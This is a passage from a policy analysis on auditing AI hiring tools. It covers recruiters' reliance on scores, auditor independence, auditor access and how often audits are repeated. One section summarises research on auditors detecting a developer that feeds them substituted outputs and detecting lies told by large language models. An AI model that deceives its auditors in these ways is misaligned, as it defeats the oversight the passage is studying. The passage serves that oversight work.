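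Whether a law applies depends only on the level of reliance. An employer may argue that its recruiters follow the tool because it is usually right. That may be a good defence of the tool, but the employer is also admitting that the score carries a lot of weight.

### Logs of files opened and time spent

Logs are the weakest evidence of a score's influence, because they contain no comparison between a high and a low score. But they are inexpensive and cover every applicant. If they show that nobody opened an application, then nobody's judgement of it can have affected the result.

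Review time is harder to interpret. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says there is no ideal time for a review because it depends on the context. Simple arithmetic can still rule out some claims about how thorough a review was. A recruiter with 400 applications and four hours has 36 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file. The EDPS recommends measuring reviewers' average reaction time, but an average can hide an important pattern, such as a reviewer spending five minutes on each high scorer and three seconds on everyone else.

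Logs of opened files can disprove a claim that people considered every application, but they can't prove it, because they don't show whether anyone read the files. Recruiters may leave a page open over lunch, or download 50 CVs at once and read them carefully offline. A company that knows inspectors count opened files could also have staff click through all of them.

### When nobody looks at the rest

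Any test that starts from the files people opened fails if the score decides which files they open. Positions in the Pymetrics study drew 2,404 applications on average. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection. They also cite earlier research on smaller pools, in which 18% to 31% of applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist. The same software can therefore carry much more weight when more people apply.

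Suppose a recruiter opens the 100 highest-scoring applications out of 2,404, covers up the scores, and picks 20 people on merit. An altered-score test on the opened files would find no reliance at all. But an applicant in the top 100 has on average a 20% chance of advancing, and the one ranked 101st has none. The auditor has to start from the whole pool:

chance of advancing = chance that someone opens the file × chance of advancing once it is open

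To find out how the score affected applicants whose files nobody opened, an auditor can pick some of those files at random and mix them, without scores, into the recruiters' normal work. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a similar mix to keep reviewers alert. If recruiters advance 10 of 100 such applicants, then about 230 of the 2,304 whose files stayed closed would have passed a human reading (margin of error: about 95 to 370). Even if the employer couldn't have interviewed 230 more people, the score decided which qualified people got a chance.

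The ICO found this pattern in British employers' use of recruitment tools. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports that most employers considered their tools decision support but in practice used them to make solely automated decisions. Managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. In the ICO's case study, a manager trained to review everyone concentrates on the candidates marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It gives no figures for how common this was. Its broader point is that one hiring round can involve real human judgement for successful candidates but none for those rejected. A single average for the whole round would therefore be misleading, so an auditor should report reliance separately for high, middling and low scores.

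A score can carry weight even when recruiters are formally free to choose anyone. In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, the platform invited 25,536 applicants for one junior engineering job to an AI interview, and three-quarters did not complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted these applicants, but in practice they didn't consider them.

### When the score overlaps with other criteria

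New York City's rule covers, among other cases, a score that has more weight than any other criterion. When criteria overlap, there may be no single answer to which one has the most weight. For example, a tool that reads CVs will usually favour the same people as a recruiter who reads CVs.

Suppose a recruiter calculates each applicant's total by adding 40% of the software's score to 60% of her own rating of the CV. The score and the rating vary equally across applicants and have a correlation of 0.8, so applicants who do well on one usually do well on the other. How much of the variation in the totals comes from each?

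| Way of dividing the credit | Score | CV rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the recruiter's formula | 40% | 60% |
| Variation explained if the score gets credit first | 86% | 14% |
| Variation explained if the CV rating gets credit first | 6% | 94% |

All three rows describe the same recruiter and the same decisions. Most of the variation is common to both criteria, so whichever is credited first also gets credit for the shared part. An employer's expert could therefore honestly testify that the CV outweighs the score while an applicant's expert testified to the opposite, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement.

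The causal definition avoids this dispute because it concerns the score alone. The auditor checks whether the decision would change if the score on this file were 20 points lower and the CV stayed the same. In the example, the total would fall by 8 points, and the auditor could count how many applicants that would put below the line. An inspector couldn't use this count to determine whether the score has "more weight than any other criterion", which is the test in New York's wording. It would be better for a law to limit how many decisions may change with the score.

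Employers can't avoid the measurement by pointing out that recruiters chose the qualities the software looks for. The ICO doesn't accept that choice as proof of human involvement, and a recruiter can rely completely on a score she helped design.

### Staff who know that someone is watching

An audit may change how much people rely on a score, and the direction isn't obvious. Recruiters who know the files are a test may read them more carefully than usual, which makes their reliance look low. Monitoring can also make people defer more to the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from openly questioning an algorithm, and cites the Polish job centres, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

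Recruiters may work differently when they know they are being audited. An auditor can reduce this problem by examining records from before anyone knew about the audit and by mixing test files into ordinary work. She can also compare review times. If recruiters spent four minutes on each test file but 30 seconds on each application the month before, the test didn't measure how they normally work.

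A company can also stage overrides. Suppose managers tell recruiters to override the software in 5% of cases, and the recruiters pick those cases at random and follow the score in the rest. The override rate would look like evidence of independent thought. But in an altered-score test, these recruiters would advance 95% of files with a high score and 5% of those with a low one, a gap of 90 percentage points. The quota barely reduces measured reliance, which is a good reason to prefer an experiment to an override rate. The Dutch Data Protection Authority accordingly treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

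Staged overrides may also leave traces in the records. They tend to lack reasons that refer to anything in the file, cluster at the end of the month, or favour applicants who had already withdrawn.

### Experiments on real applicants

Randomly withholding scores from live applications means treating some applicants differently. If the tool finds good people whom recruiters would miss, applicants without a score are at a disadvantage. That may have happened at micro1, where 46% of the people shortlisted with the AI report passed a final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The hiring managers didn't know who had been in which group. But before the experiment nobody knew for sure whether the report helped, and a person still decided on each application in both groups. The Dane County experiment, where people's freedom was at stake, had approval from Harvard University's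 ethics board.

Attaching a false score to a live application is much harder to justify, because a real person could lose a job over it. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only where the test doesn't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. The Dutch draft and the ICO's toolkit don't state that condition, but a regulator should insist on it. Auditors can easily meet it by using test files for invented people.

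Recruiters' interests matter too, because the auditor deceives them for a while. Telling them in advance that some files will be tests, without saying which, seems a reasonable compromise, particularly if the employer is not allowed to use the results to discipline anyone.

### The records a law would have to require

All of these measurements require records, and an employer that doesn't want to know the answer has little reason to keep them. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This suggests how much evidence matters to the people affected, but Stewart stresses that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases get that far and doesn't prove that access wins cases.

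Regulators already recommend some of the records. The ICO's toolkit asks for a log of overrides with reasons. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* reports that the ICO's draft guidance stresses clear records of how and when a human took part, and says that spot checks aren't enough because a person must assess every decision. A log of overrides alone would be of little use here, since it omits all the applicants whose rejection nobody questioned. To measure reliance, an inspector would need the following for each application:

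| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The score, label and list position that the recruiter saw, with the cut-off and the software version | Looking for jumps at a cut-off; using software faults and updates as tests |
| When each reader opened and closed the file | Counting people rejected unread; comparing time spent on high and low scorers |
| The decision, its time, and whether it was part of a bulk action | Finding batches of rejections |
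| Reasons for every override and for a random sample of agreements | Checking whether reasons refer to the file |
| For a random sample, a judgement recorded before the score appeared | Calculating how often the score changes minds |
| Whether the system withheld the score, or the file was a test | Comparing the arms of an experiment |

Software can create most of these records automatically. The early judgements take staff time, but sampling one application in twenty would mean only 20 files from a pool of 400. The records also amount to surveillance of recruiters, so a law should require codes instead of names and forbid anything as intrusive as recording keystrokes.

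The duty to keep records has to apply to every employer that uses a score, including those that say the score hardly matters. Colorado's record-keeping rule is too narrow because it binds only employers that the law covers. Employers should keep the records for at least as long as a rejected applicant has to complain.

### A protocol for an inspector

The steps below start with checks that need few resources and move to experiments only where necessary. They include the randomised displays, readings without scores, decision times and correction rates that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends for studies of recruiters and AI.

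1. Get the employer's claim in writing before testing it. It should name the jobs, the people who decide, and what they do with the score. The inspector also fixes in advance the gap that will count as substantial reliance. No law gives a figure, so the regulator has to choose one, for instance 20 points on borderline files.
2. Take records from a period before the employer knew about the inspection, and choose the vacancies at random.
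3. Count the rejected applicants whose files nobody opened. If the software's ranking or cut-off determined which files stayed closed, the score decided those cases and no experiment is necessary.
4. Compare the time spent on high, middling and low scorers with the time it takes to read a typical application.
5. Look for a jump in decisions at every cut-off or colour band that recruiters see, and ask what else changes there.
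6. Draw at least 100 applications at random from those that the score pushed down the list. Have two recruiters read each one separately without the score, and record how many they would advance and how often they disagree with each other.
7. Run an altered-score test with at least 100 borderline files per arm, spread over as many recruiters as possible and mixed into ordinary work. Each recruiter should see a given file only once.
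8. Compare the whole margin of error with the figure from step 1. The hotel group's range of 72 to 88 points is far above 20, so a claim that its recruiters decide for themselves fails. The bank's range of −9 to +19 is below 20, so its claim stands, though the inspector can't say that the score has no influence. If the range includes 20, the result is inconclusive.
9. In an inconclusive case, add more files or have the employer withhold scores at random on live vacancies for several months.
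10. Check that recruiters worked at their usual speed during the test, and read the reasons for a sample of overrides.
11. Report the gap and its margin separately for each type of job, for high and low scores, and for each group of applicants large enough to measure, along with the share of people rejected unread.

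## Who should do the audit, and what must they be able to see?

Someone other than the audited company should choose the auditor and set the fee. The best evidence for this comes from factories in India. The auditor should also see both the software and records of real decisions. The evidence for this comes from a hiring vendor that twice let outsiders examine it, and from a laboratory study of what auditors gain by seeing more.

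### When a company picks its own auditor

Suppose the sorting chain needs an audit and asks two firms for quotes. One wants to see the recruiters' logs and warns that the result may look bad. The other will work from a spreadsheet of scores for half the price. The chain hires the second firm, and the next year the first firm leaves the logs out of its quote. Auditors now earn more by looking less closely, even though nobody has lied or offered a bribe.

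Financial auditors and credit agencies face the same pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business to lose. Some researchers argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing who picks and pays them might achieve little.

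### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its air and water. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

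Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
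- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each reading with the repeat:

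error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the errors for water and for air separately, then gave the two averages equal weight.

To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell there.

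Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors under the old arrangement reported as within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher than repeat visits found. The new arrangement cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulates, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked at the same time for plants that chose their auditor and plants that could not. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants that could not choose, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is also evidence that auditors can avoid favouring their clients.

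Pollution also fell under the new arrangement. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with repeat visits. Without repeat visits, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. If the fee were below the cost of the work, even a neutral auditor would have to skip readings.

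The state's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research. 3ie's summary does not cover the accuracy of the audits that followed.

### How far the result applies to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their finding about who picks and pays the auditor seems most likely to carry over, because an employer that can replace its auditor has the same influence over it as a factory that can.

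Audits of automated decision systems should be easier to recheck than audits of an industrial plant's emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same file and should get exactly the same number. If a regulator repeated a random 20% of audits, an auditor who did ten a year would have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated that year (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

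Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a score predicts good work or whether a test file was borderline. A bonus for matching the second auditor's conclusions would then reward the first for guessing them. A regulator should limit such bonuses to figures that both auditors can calculate from the same records.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing similar measurements. But a firm that understands CV ranking may know little about video interviews, so a regulator would have to choose at random from the firms qualified for each kind of tool.

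The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. A permanent scheme would probably need a levy on employers or vendors. They would still pay for audits but would no longer decide who got the money. According to the California Assembly's privacy committee, Anthropic has proposed something similar for advanced AI models, with government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of any one developer.

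The fall in emissions is less likely to carry over to audits of automated decision systems than the improvement in reporting. Gujarat's regulator enforced fixed limits and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment, whereas New York City's audit rule sets no limit that a tool must meet.

The new arrangement also didn't lead more plants to submit audits. About 70% did so in each group, and the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance. Some of the plants that didn't submit audits had closed or claimed to be exempt. Neutral auditors therefore wouldn't solve New York's problem of null compliance, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it never gets an auditor.

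### California's rules on independence

California's AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register, still lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, but regulates their relationship. Under the final text on CalMatters, an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest.

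Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a system they helped to design or operate. A person may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. The audit firm also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers removed that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job as soon as her part in the audit ends.

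The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting the requirements on this list if they comply with the state's accountancy law and with the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the state agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the audit law, it must notify the state accountancy board, which investigates.

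Accountants who use this exemption must still meet their own code's requirements on independence and competence, and they don't have to follow two sets of rules. But the accountancy board may have to judge whether someone tested a machine-learning model properly, which is far from its usual work.

Gujarat's old rules resembled California's AB 1405, but they also required an audit firm to leave a plant after three years, which the California rules do not. AB 1405 should stop the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as a consultant auditing a model she built, but an auditor will still know that a disappointed client can hire someone else.

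### Two examinations of one vendor

Pymetrics, which sells game-based hiring tests, let outside researchers examine its models twice. It funded the earlier study, in which Northeastern University researchers examined seven models. Two of that study's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also co-wrote the vendor's own published analysis of its results. Bommasani and colleagues carried out the 2026 study under a data agreement between Pymetrics and a university.

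| | Earlier study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Control over results | Pymetrics paid before the researchers delivered results, and they kept the right to publish | Pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings |
| What the researchers could see | Source code and data for seven models, including a constraint against adverse impact | Scores and recommendations for 4.2 million real applications, with an ID for each applicant |
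| What they could not see | How real applicants fared once employers used the models | How Pymetrics developed the models, what employers did with the recommendations, and how good the applicants were |

Bommasani and colleagues could see that Pymetrics's safeguard had often failed, but they couldn't tell whether the vendor could have built a fairer model at a similar cost. An auditor with access to both the outcomes and the training process could have traced a gap in one job to the way the vendor trained that job's model.

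The 2026 agreement is a useful model for other audits. Pymetrics had 30 days to read a paper before publication, and the only thing it could require the researchers to delete was confidential information. The agreement defined this as written scientific, business or financial information that the company had clearly marked and that wasn't already public. Pymetrics could ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper mention its efforts.

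But the agreement had a serious weakness, because either side could end it with 30 days' notice and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. They could still have published, but perhaps only an incomplete analysis. Pymetrics let them finish, but another company might not. The researchers also had to delete the data when the agreement expired and could not share it, so nobody can use their copy to check the results.

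The auditors also depended on the vendor, Pymetrics, because only it could run their simulation of how applicants would have fared with its other models.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms. The worry is reasonable, because a vendor whose pooled figures look good has little to gain from letting outsiders break them down by job.

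### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor could learn about the shop chain's tool | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: she submits applications and sees the scores | Whether changing one detail, such as a name or a graduation date, changes the score | How real applicants fared, or why the score changed |
| The model itself: code, internal calculations and training data | What information affects the score, and whether the vendor tried to limit bias | Which version scored the woman with the 64, and what the recruiter did with her score |
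| Operating data and logs | Real applicants' selection rates, the cut-off in use, and how many applications nobody opened | Whether recruiters read the files they opened |
| Staff and documents | Instructions, training and workload, and, with recruiters' cooperation, how far altered scores change their decisions | Whether people work as they say they do |

An auditor needs access to both the vendor, which has the model, and the employer, which has the records of decisions and employs the recruiters. A law that gives her access to only one of them will leave her without the evidence held by the other.

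AB 1405 gives auditors no right to see either. It only requires them to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. According to the Assembly committee, Illinois's SB 315 would give auditors of the largest AI developers access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. California's AB 1018, still pending in July, had a similar provision for automated decision systems.

### How much access is enough?

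In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit improves when the auditor has more resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each one could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, as a stand-in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

In the first test, the auditors estimated how unequally a model treated two groups:

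fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers built 1,650 small models with different gaps. Giving the auditor a larger network cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was reasonably large. Letting the auditor see inside the model cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

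In the second test, the developer was dishonest and sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different query, chosen to look plausible. The researchers measured how often an auditor would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 50%, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 8 percentage points on average, and seeing all the model's internal layers raised the rate to about 69%. More queries barely helped beyond roughly 100 per model.

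In the third test, the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. They scored 90% with 3,000 sample exchanges and no view inside the model. When they could also see one internal layer, they scored 98%, or 92% with only 100 exchanges. But they did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Auditors with the most data and access fell from 99% to 67%, and more data sometimes made them worse.

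Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. This could settle some disputes with vendors, because an auditor who only needs an impact ratio can ask for more data instead of source code.

The exact figures shouldn't go into a law, though, because the models in the first two tests took only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, and a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources. "Data" in this study also means queries to a model, not records of what recruiters did with its scores, so the results don't apply to measuring reliance.

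### Checking that it is the system in use

The auditor also has to know that she is examining the system that scores real applicants. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both arrangements, so a plant could have turned on its pollution controls for the day. A software company could show an auditor a fairer version than the one its customers use, or the wrong version by mistake. Goyal and colleagues' second test suggests that she can't count on noticing the difference from the outputs alone.

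Reproducing old scores is a good safeguard against the auditor being given a substitute model. She picks applications at random from the employer's records, runs them through the model she was given, and compares the results with the scores recruiters saw at the time. Pymetrics' models always gave the same result for the same input, so any mismatch would have needed an explanation. If a substitute model scored only 5% of applications differently, a sample of 100 would contain at least one mismatch 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Software built on a language model may score the same application slightly differently each time, so the auditor would first have to measure that variation.

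The auditor should get the old scores from the employer and the model from the vendor, because the two companies would then have to work together to fake a match. Unannounced checks also help, as do test applications that the auditor sends through the ordinary website. Vendors can also keep a digital fingerprint of each version of the model, a code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### Who can redact or block a report

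Even full access for an auditor is of little use to the public if the company can stop her from publishing what she finds. Developers of advanced AI models have recently agreed to several kinds of outside evaluation, with different terms on publication.

- Anthropic cannot veto reports by the embedded staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, but can require narrow redactions, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026).
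- OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports of its four embedded assessors and ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's August report on a hacking incident involving its agents, Goyal and colleagues note.
- Six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). It is too early to say how far they will be able to redact the auditors' reports.

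Nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so a company that can redact "non-public" information, rather than only "confidential" information, has close to a veto over what the investigator can publish.

Under Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, evaluators would publish their view of whether a developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate and how much the redactions mattered. If hiring audits worked this way, an applicant would at least know that something was missing and whether the auditor thought it important.

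### Trade secrets and applicants' privacy

Vendors have good reason to worry about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders, using only queries, worked out features of a model, extracted its training data or copied its abilities. The business groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to be required to protect trade secrets unless the law compelled disclosure. That request is fair, and a law can combine this duty with penalties for leaks.

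Depending on what she needs, the auditor can also examine code on the vendor's premises and take away only her results. Or the vendor can run tests that she designs, as Pymetrics did, if she can check some of the results independently. Researchers are developing cryptographic audits, which would let a company prove facts about a model without revealing the model or its data.

None of this justifies hiding selection rates. They describe what happened to people, and a competitor couldn't rebuild the software from them. When a company and its auditor disagree about a redaction, the regulator should see the full report and decide. AB 1405 also lets auditors redact their own trade secrets from the procedures they file for the public register, so applicants might not be able to find out how an auditor tests a tool.

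Audits also pose a risk to applicants, who gave their details to get a job. The 2026 Pymetrics agreement required the university to encrypt the data, keep a log of who used it and not try to identify anyone. The researchers got ID numbers instead of names, so they couldn't use names to estimate the race of applicants who hadn't stated it. Where privacy rules forbid even following an anonymous ID from one employer to another, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies watch unemployment and the length of job searches instead. Those figures would be a poor substitute, because agencies couldn't use them to connect anyone's long search to a particular vendor.

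Published results can identify people in small groups even without names. If a table shows that two Black women applied for an accounting job and neither passed, their colleagues could work out who they were. The auditor can give the exact figures to the regulator and combine small groups in the public report.

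## How often must an audit be repeated?

Once a year is a sensible minimum for an outside audit, but no single interval suits everything an auditor measures. An audit describes one version of the software, one cut-off, one set of jobs, one pool of applicants and the habits of one group of staff, and any of these can change soon after the audit.

### New software, cut-offs and jobs

A new version of a model can reverse a bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 large language models screen pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured the white names by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, favoured the Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini,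 from March 2026, had no detectable gap.

The researchers gave these models a short instruction and did not test finished hiring products. The models also differ in size, not just age. Still, a vendor that builds its product on another company's model could inherit a change like this without altering its own code. Newer models aren't always fairer. The largest racial gap Gao and colleagues found, 3 points in favour of Black names, was in a 2024 model from Meta.

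A new cut-off can change the impact ratio even if nobody touches the software. Suppose the scores at the shop chain follow a bell curve for each sex, with the same spread but a slightly lower average for women:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.77 |

At the sorting chain, the cut-off changes with the number of applicants, even though nobody decides to change it. The recruiter always opens 20 applications, which is half of them when 40 people apply and 5% when 400 do. The ratio would be about 0.9 in an audit done in a quiet month and below the four-fifths threshold in one done in a busy month.

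New jobs are a simpler case, because the model for a job the chain adds later may not have existed when the auditor visited.

### Barcelona from 2017 to 2022

The figures can also change greatly without any known change to the system. In the records of Barcelona's employment agency, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. As Galdón-Clavell points out, an auditor would have reported a large gender gap in 2017 and a small one in 2022. An audit of either year alone could not have shown which way the gap was moving.

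The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. This fall explains part of the improvement, because the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 percentage points in 2022 even if the ratio between the two groups' rates had stayed the same. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the lower rate was about 0.69 of the higher one in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022, so the process would have failed the four-fifths rule in 2017 and passed it in 2022.

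Galdón-Clavell can't say whether the process became fairer or whether the growing competition changed who reached the shortlist. She found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. The data run from September 2017 to September 2022, so the first and last years are incomplete and seasonal hiring could explain some of the difference.

### Staff who come to trust or ignore the score

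People's reliance on a tool can change even if the software stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe three ways this can happen. People may come to trust a tool and stop checking it. They may tire of its warnings and ignore them, which is known in medicine as alert fatigue. Or they may gradually learn when it is right. Of the 274 randomised trials in their review, only 51 dealt with such changes.

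Pretrial releases in Kentucky rose slightly after the state's 2011 bail law, but within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform, according to Stevenson and Doleac. The share of defendants whom judges released without bail money rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, The Intercept reported. The abstract of Stevenson's study, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), describes judges returning to "their previous habits".

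Kentucky adopted a different risk tool in 2013, so it isn't a clean example of reliance changing while the software stays the same. Its laws also changed to give judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, according to Criminal Legal News. But Virginia's judges also seemed to use their sentencing score less over time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes this decline and finds no evidence that judges rely on such tools too much. It also warns that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. Recruiters, who have many more files and less time for each, could easily come to rely on scores more over time.

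An auditor who measures reliance in the software's first month may therefore get a very different answer from one who measures it a year later. Wang and Baiocchi split the later effect into two parts:

effect after long use = effect on first use + effect of habituation

They apply this to outcomes, such as patients' health, but it works for decisions too. Suppose that raising the score on a borderline file makes a new user 20 percentage points more likely to advance it, and a user with a year's experience 45 points more likely. Habituation then accounts for 25 of the 45 points, and an audit in the first month would have missed those 25.

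An employer can separate habituation from other changes over the year by introducing the software to randomly chosen recruiters at different times. At the end of the year, the auditor gives the same test files to recruiters who have just started using it and to those who have used it for months. Wang and Baiocchi also propose having some people stop using the tool at different times, to test whether they have lost the skill of judging without it. Their design needs enough recruiters to divide into several groups, so it suits a large employer or a vendor with many clients.

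They also criticise experiments that show or hide the score case by case, as in Dane County, because seeing the score on one case may change how a person decides the next. The Dane County researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

### New York's second round of audits

New York City requires yearly audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, which they consider a sign of mixed compliance. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may have stopped using or selling the tool, or posted the new report where the researchers didn't find it. The search also ended in early November 2024, when any report from the last weeks of 2023 was not yet due for renewal.

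Nearly every successor audit was done by the same auditor as the previous one and used the same type of data, but the data were not always new. The 2024 audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 audit. RippleMatch, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, used more recent data, while Paradox, another hiring vendor, combined recent and older data.

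An audit that reuses last year's records can't detect anything that has happened since. Adding new records to old ones is better, but it dilutes a recent change. If women's selection rate falls from 50% to 40% and half of the records are old, the audit will report 45%. A law should therefore limit the age of the data as well as the age of the audit, and require separate results for the latest period.

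Even with new data, the two years were hard to compare. The reports didn't give version numbers or otherwise indicate whether the tool had changed substantially, so Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a different impact ratio reflected new software or different applicants. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. They recommend that audits state the tool's version and that employers keep old audits online and send each new one to a public register, all of which would cost very little.

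### How many applicants a repeat audit needs

A small employer may not have enough applicants for a yearly audit to detect a serious change. Suppose the shop chain used to select half of the men and half of the women who applied, and a software update cuts the women's rate to 40%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

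people in each group. The 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection (known as the test's power), and the middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The same number applies whether the auditor compares women with men after the update, or women after the update with women before it.

If 30 women apply each quarter, the wait depends on the size of the fall:

| Women's selection rate falls from 50% to | People needed in each group | Time to collect 30 a quarter |
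|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 9 months |
| 40% | 385 | Over 3 years |
| 45% | 1,560 | 13 years |

A yearly audit would include only 120 women and would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall to 40%. If far more men than women apply, the auditor needs only about 190 women, but reaching that number still takes more than a year and a half.

Testing more often doesn't solve this problem, and it raises the risk of a false alarm. An employer that tests each quarter's new applicants at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing has changed. Statisticians have developed tests that control false alarms over repeated checks, though these tests can't make up for missing applicants. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) cites work on such tests by Chugg and colleagues.

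When only the software has changed, an auditor can run a set of old applications through both versions and see whose results change, without waiting for new applicants.

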